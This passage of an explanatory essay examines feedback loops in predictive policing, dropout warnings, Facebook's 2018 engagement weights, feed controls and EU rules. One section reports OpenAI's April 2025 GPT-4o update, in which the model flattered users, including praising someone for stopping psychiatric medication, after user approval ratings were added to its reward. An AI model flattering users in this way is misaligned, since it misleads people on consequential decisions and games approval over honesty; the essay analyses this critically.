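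At average patrol times, crime was 7.4% lower with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% lower with the analysts' maps. These estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) then used arrest records from the trial to test whether the algorithm had changed whom the police arrested. The table combines the three divisions and counts only arrests of Black, Latino and white people. Some figures are adjusted because one division had fewer days with the algorithm's maps.

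| | Days with analysts' maps | Days with the algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests across the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black, Latino and white shares | 41%, 45%, 14% | 41%, 46%, 13% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black, Latino and white shares | 49%, 40%, 12% | 56%, 34%, 10% |

The researchers compared arrests within each division and found that neither difference in racial shares was statistically significant. Arrests inside the boxes almost doubled, but the algorithm had also picked places with about twice as much reported crime. Arrests per reported crime fell in one division and didn't change significantly in the other two.

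This is good evidence that replacing the analysts' maps with the algorithm's did not greatly change the racial make-up of arrests across the divisions. It doesn't show that the arrests were fair. Officers had a map on every day of the trial, so if both kinds of map sent them to the same overpoliced streets, there would be no difference to find. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether arrests were biased in the first place. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest.

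The result for the boxes is less certain because it is based on few arrests. In the Southwest division, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 4 points lower in the algorithm's boxes to 17 points higher, so the trial could have missed a substantial shift.

The trial also does not test the feedback loop in the Oakland simulation. That simulation used drug crimes, while the Los Angeles algorithm used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report themselves. The trial also switched between the algorithm's and the analysts' maps from day to day within the same divisions. If patrols gradually distorted the crime records, both the algorithm and the analysts would have used the distorted records on later days, so comparing the two kinds of day could have missed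 much of the effect.

It is also unclear whether the patrols caused the extra arrests in the algorithm's boxes, because these places might have had more arrests on any day. The algorithm and the analysts both prepared a map every day, but officers received only one. The researchers could have compared arrests in the algorithm's boxes on days when officers received its map and on days when they received the analysts' map, to see what difference the patrols made.

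Two of the paper's three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, co-founded the software company PredPol, according to a disclosure in the journal version. This is a good reason to want independent tests, though it doesn't invalidate the random assignment.

### PredPol's predictions in other cities

In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo published an independent analysis of more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties. They found that the software had tended to target neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents. The predictions show where the software recommended patrols, but not whether officers followed the recommendations. The journalists also obtained arrest data from 11 police departments, and found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were about the same on days with and without a prediction. The predictions may therefore have had little effect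 on day-to-day arrests. Patrols could still have affected stops, or affected arrests in ways that built up over months.

In 2023 The Markup examined 23,631 crime predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, all for places that police had not patrolled at the predicted time. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. With no patrols there, officers couldn't have made the predictions fail by deterring crime. This avoids part of the missing-outcome problem, although the places officers skipped may have differed from those they visited.

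Any particular crime is rare in one small area during one shift, so even useful software could have a success rate below 0.5%. If randomly chosen boxes had matched a crime 0.1% of the time, a rate of 0.4% would have been four times as high. To judge whether the software was useful, Plainfield would have needed a comparison with random selection and evidence that sending an officer would have prevented the crime.

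Other studies of predictive policing have found mixed results. In Atlanta, crime fell by 8% and 9% in two areas that tried PredPol in 2013, while it rose elsewhere. But according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, more rigorous tests tend to find smaller effects, and a randomised trial of another system in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) used features of one large jurisdiction's patrol policy to isolate the effect of sending police to boxes on the map where crime was predicted, and found that it reduced serious property crime. Forecasts can deter crime only if police act on them, so the difference from Shreveport may be due to how much officers changed their patrols.

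The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company behind it, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and some of its engineers moved to SoundThinking, which sells software for directing patrols. Governments are still investing in crime forecasts. In August 2025 the British government announced £4 million for prototypes of an interactive crime map, due by April 2026, and said it wanted the full system running by 2030.

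### Ways to measure a score's effect

Random assignment is the clearest way to test whether dropout warnings work, provided that the trial lasts long enough and measures the right outcome. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial that began in 2014 in 73 American schools, about half of which were randomly chosen to adopt a warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but suspensions and low grades had not. A trial in 41 schools had similar results after two years. Neither trial could measure the long-term effect on graduation, which researchers were able to study using Wisconsin's records.

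A cut-off lets researchers estimate an effect years later without having planned a trial, but it uses the data much less efficiently than a trial. The Wisconsin estimate for the high-risk label had a margin of error of plus or minus 6.8 points. If the department had instead used a lottery to decide which of the same 1,888 pupils got the label, the margin would have been about 3.4 points, assuming a graduation rate of around 80% to 85%. That is small enough to distinguish a 5-point gain from no effect. A lottery among pupils with nearly equal scores would also arguably have been no less fair than the cut-off, which separated them by tiny differences in an uncertain prediction.

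Researchers can use recorded predictions to estimate the effect of predictions on people far from any cut-off, but only if similar people received different predictions for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Retraining the model each year creates some of these differences, but the years also differ in other ways, such as a new exam or a pandemic. An agency could get better evidence by adding a small random amount to each score and recording both the original and the changed score. It would also need to record who saw the score and what they did next. Otherwise, if outcomes did not change, researchers couldn't tell whether the help had failed or nobody had offered any.

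Zezulka and Genin recommend designing public systems so that agencies can evaluate them after launch, for instance by making some decisions at random. This would also help with retraining, because successful warnings make high-risk pupils look safe in the new data. A department could hide the scores of a small random group of pupils from staff and use that group's results to estimate the risk pupils face without a warning.

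Hiding scores would harm some pupils if the warnings work. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each year group, and about 7,150 of them would be labelled high-risk. Hiding the scores of 5% of these would affect about 360 pupils. If the label raises on-time graduation by 5 percentage points, about 18 fewer of them would graduate on time. The department would have to decide whether better evidence for later year groups was worth that loss, which it could reduce by ending the trial as soon as the benefit was clear.

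## Incidents at Facebook and OpenAI, and rules on feedback loops

When a company changes a ranking or a chatbot for everyone at once, outsiders have no comparison group and must work out what happened from company documents and news reports. Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed and OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT are unusually well documented. In both cases, the company gave more weight to certain responses from users and got more of something it hadn't wanted.

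### Facebook's points for "meaningful" interactions

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He said research had found passive viewing to be worse for well-being, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report, found in leaked memos and training videos that the company also had a commercial reason. It feared that people who interacted less would eventually leave.

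The new measure, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave points to each kind of response. Staff had little more than a month to choose the numbers. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes for CNN Business how they did it. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post after getting such feedback. An internal note listed these points for the first half of 2018:

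| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare (roughly, five or more different words) | 30 |

The company could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

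In an invented example, a photograph of a dog gets 200 likes from friends, which earns 200 points if friends' responses count in full. A post about immigration gets 20 likes, 30 angry reactions and 40 comments from people arguing, which earns 1,370 points. A five-word insult earned as many points as a five-word compliment. If all those people were strangers, the immigration post would still earn 411 points, about twice as many as the dog photograph.

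The surveys could help Facebook choose these numbers but could not determine them. Many users said they didn't much value having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends. A reshare with a few words of text still counted as much as a comment. The experiments on extra feedback measured what made people post more, which was what the company needed. Ward's example of the politician with the nursing home illustrates that a commercial motive doesn't show the public reason was bad. But when Facebook repeatedly surveyed its users in the summer of 2018, many thought their feeds had got worse.

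The change mostly worked by the company's own measures, slowing the fall in comments and raising the number of people using Facebook each day.

### Publishers and parties change what they post

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that the most divisive posts were the ones that spread. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Its posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching people. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to make bad content. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of that year, so he had an interest in getting Facebook to change how it ranked posts.

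Facebook's researchers found evidence for part of his complaint. In November 2018 they reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that they saw the same pattern when they looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites. In their memo, they predicted that some publishers would exploit this.

An internal report from April 2019 described political parties doing much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that they used harsh attacks on opponents because these got the most engagement. According to Hagey and Horwitz, some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

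These reports concern the supply of posts, which experiments on individual users' feeds can't measure. They also describe most of a feedback loop, in which Facebook's model predicted which posts people would comment on or reshare, the ranking promoted those posts, and parties responded by writing more of them. Users' reactions to the new posts would have entered the company's data, although the reports don't cover a later round of training.

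### Repairs, and Facebook's reply

In 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting posts that reached people through long chains of reshares. Staff later focused on a part of the ranking that promoted posts predicted to attract comments and shares further down such a chain. Early tests suggested that weakening this part for civic and health topics reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

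Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other topics. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook could therefore reject a fix because it lowered MSI, although MSI had helped to create the problem. If angry arguments earn many points, almost any effective way of reducing them will lower MSI.

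The "angry" reaction has a similar history. While Facebook was setting the weights, an employee asked whether counting reactions five times as much as likes would fill the feed with controversy. In 2019, data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook first cut the weight of "angry" to 1.5 points and then, around October 2020, to zero. A planning document mentions a discussion with the communications staff about whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. According to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarised a Washington Post investigation, users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before, despite fears that engagement would fall.

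A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests before the launch. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions" and said some of them had been growing for decades. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that the points had changed what parties posted.

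Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, replied to the Journal's whole series of articles in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021). He denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research and accused the reporters of selecting quotations to make complex questions look simple. He wrote that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good, but he did not discuss the 2018 weights.

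### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's incident was much shorter. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted examples of the model's extravagant praise, including a reply that congratulated someone for stopping prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

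OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' approval became part of training. After a model has learned from example answers, OpenAI has it write replies to many prompts, scores each reply, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the reply is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

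An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Someone tells a chatbot about a plan to resign and live on savings that will last a month. A candid reply scores 8 points on the main signal and 4 on the signal from users, while a flattering reply scores 5 on the main signal and 9 on the signal from users.

| Weight on users' approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
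|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The flattering reply scores higher once users' approval counts for more than 37.5% of the total. Changing that weight does not make either signal less accurate. The thumbs ratings may be an excellent measure of which reply people like, but the developers still have to decide how much that should count.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests of mathematics, coding, general chat and other areas, and the results looked good. It also gave the new model to a small group of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. Two years earlier, researchers at Anthropic had reported that human raters sometimes preferred well-written flattery to the truth.

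The A/B test was especially unlikely to help, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, just as a model trained on clicks does well on held-out clicks. OpenAI chose the users' ratings over the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

The company's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The longer account added changes to the way OpenAI approves a release:

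- Problems of behaviour, including deception and personality, can block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.
- Tests for flattery become part of the release process.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and lists their known limitations.

Targeting long-term satisfaction instead doesn't remove the problem by itself. Ibrahim and colleagues found that, over three weeks, people continued to prefer asking a flattering chatbot for advice, so a measure of whether users come back might reward flattery too.

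Anthropic and OpenAI now publish results on flattery when they release models. In late 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on tests of flattery and of encouraging users' delusions, and Google said that Gemini 3 flattered less than earlier models. These are relative figures from the companies' own tests, so a fall of 75% could mean from 40% of replies to 10% or from 4% to 1%. In 2026 Cheng and colleagues published tests of 11 models that still showed a strong tendency to flatter. OpenAI had promised more personalisation in its first response to the incident, but researchers at MIT reported in 2026 that features which adapt a chatbot to its user can make flattery worse.

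### Evidence from a case without a comparison group

The documents are good evidence of who decided what, and when. They also show values that are not visible in a finished model. Nobody could tell from a Facebook feed that a comment was worth thirty likes, or that the company had weighed false content against a fall in MSI. OpenAI's account shows that the company put the ratings of a small group of users above the doubts of its own testers.

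The size of the effects is much harder to establish. The Polish party estimated its own change and blamed Facebook, but Poland had several elections in 2018 and 2019 that could have made any party's posts more negative. If a similar party that barely used Facebook had gone from 50% to 70% negative over the same period, the ranking might explain only 10 points of the Polish party's 30-point rise. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security company's finding that the share of insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Facebook introduced the new ranking during those months, but the aftermath of Spain's worst political crisis in decades could also have contributed to the rise.

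Outside researchers have had the same difficulty. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study that found a shift in favour of Republican groups towards the end of 2018. The shift broadly fits the leaked documents, but the researchers said they couldn't identify the cause without access to the algorithm. It also came most of a year after Facebook announced the change, so something else could have caused it.

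Reports differ even on basic facts. Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent on Facebook fell after the change, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz quotes a 2019 note that lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the things that rose. The two may refer to different tests or measures. The two accounts also differ on whether some replies to invitations earned 15 points or 30.

Companies could often do better than this with data they already hold. When Facebook set the "angry" weight to zero, its data scientists measured what happened to users' feeds and activity. OpenAI's A/B test also had a comparison group, so OpenAI could have measured flattery by scoring the replies for it. Neither kind of test would have shown how publishers or users adapt over several years.

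### Instructions that compete with clicks

One response is to let people tell a system what they want. On 13 October 2026 Meta announced new controls for Facebook's main feed and its short videos. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users can edit the list of interests Facebook has inferred from their behaviour, or type a request in ordinary language. When someone marks a post as interesting or not, Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. Meta says the recommendations change immediately.

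It is less clear what happens if the user's later behaviour contradicts the request. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing posts about the illness. The reader can ask it to stop, and Meta then combines that request with its existing signals. A month later the reader watches one video about the illness, and the system has to treat this as either a change of mind or a lapse. Meta explained in November that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). After that, past and present clicks presumably regain some of their influence.

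When a user asks to see less of a topic, lowering its scores can fail where a filter that removed the topic would work. A hypothetical feed ranks videos by the chance that the user will watch them, which is 10% for cooking and 15% for disasters. When the user asks for fewer disaster videos, the system halves their scores to 7.5%, so cooking comes first. After an earthquake, the chance that the user will watch a disaster video rises to 30%. Half of that is 15%, so disaster videos return to the top, perhaps just when the user most wants to avoid them. Facebook's staff once had the same problem when they tried to demote harmful posts by halving their scores. A few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they still ranked first after their scores were halved.

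Trattner wants an explicit pause or removal to last for its stated period unless the user changes it, while softer requests such as "show less" would remain open to revision. He also wants platforms to explain what they will show instead. Some flexibility may be reasonable, because topics overlap and people change their minds. But a company can't choose between these rules just by testing which one predicts clicks best. If the reader clicks on videos about the illness despite having removed the topic, a model that ignores the request will predict those clicks more accurately.

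Controls also don't help people who never open them. They give publishers little reason to change unless many people use them, so they would probably have done little about the Polish party's posts.

### The EU's duties on feedback loops and feeds

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. The European Commission's *Article 15* defines the danger as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Developers must build the system to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such loops with appropriate measures. The Act's high-risk uses include credit scoring and recruitment. Ordinary social media feeds and general-purpose chatbots are not on the list as such, so the duty would probably not have covered Facebook's ranking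 or GPT-4o.

The wording leaves other gaps. The hospital model in van Amsterdam and colleagues' work can cause deaths without learning anything after its release, so a duty limited to systems that continue to learn would not cover it. It is uncertain whether a system "continues to learn" if its developers replace a fixed model with a new one every year, as Wisconsin did with its dropout scores. The duty also concerns biased outputs, so it may not cover the heating company's forecast of 20%, which would be exactly right. A self-fulfilling model may easily meet the same article's requirement that high-risk systems perform consistently at an appropriate level of accuracy.

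The duty on feedback loops doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed it. That law came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Data Protection Report (2026) says the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in the Act's list of uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The delay gives a standards committee time to write down how developers can comply. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but as of December 2026 they can't enforce Article 15(4) against companies.

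Another law, the Digital Services Act, already applies to feeds. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and any ways users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users switch between them directly. Articles 34 and 35 apply only to services that the Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess serious risks at least once a year, including risks to elections, public debate and well-being from their recommender systems, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The steps listed in the law include changing the recommender system. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

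Article 38 also requires very large services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. This breaks the link between a user's own clicks and what that user sees next. Feedback can still occur, because a feed without profiling can rank posts by overall popularity, like the sorted song lists in Salganik and colleagues' music market.
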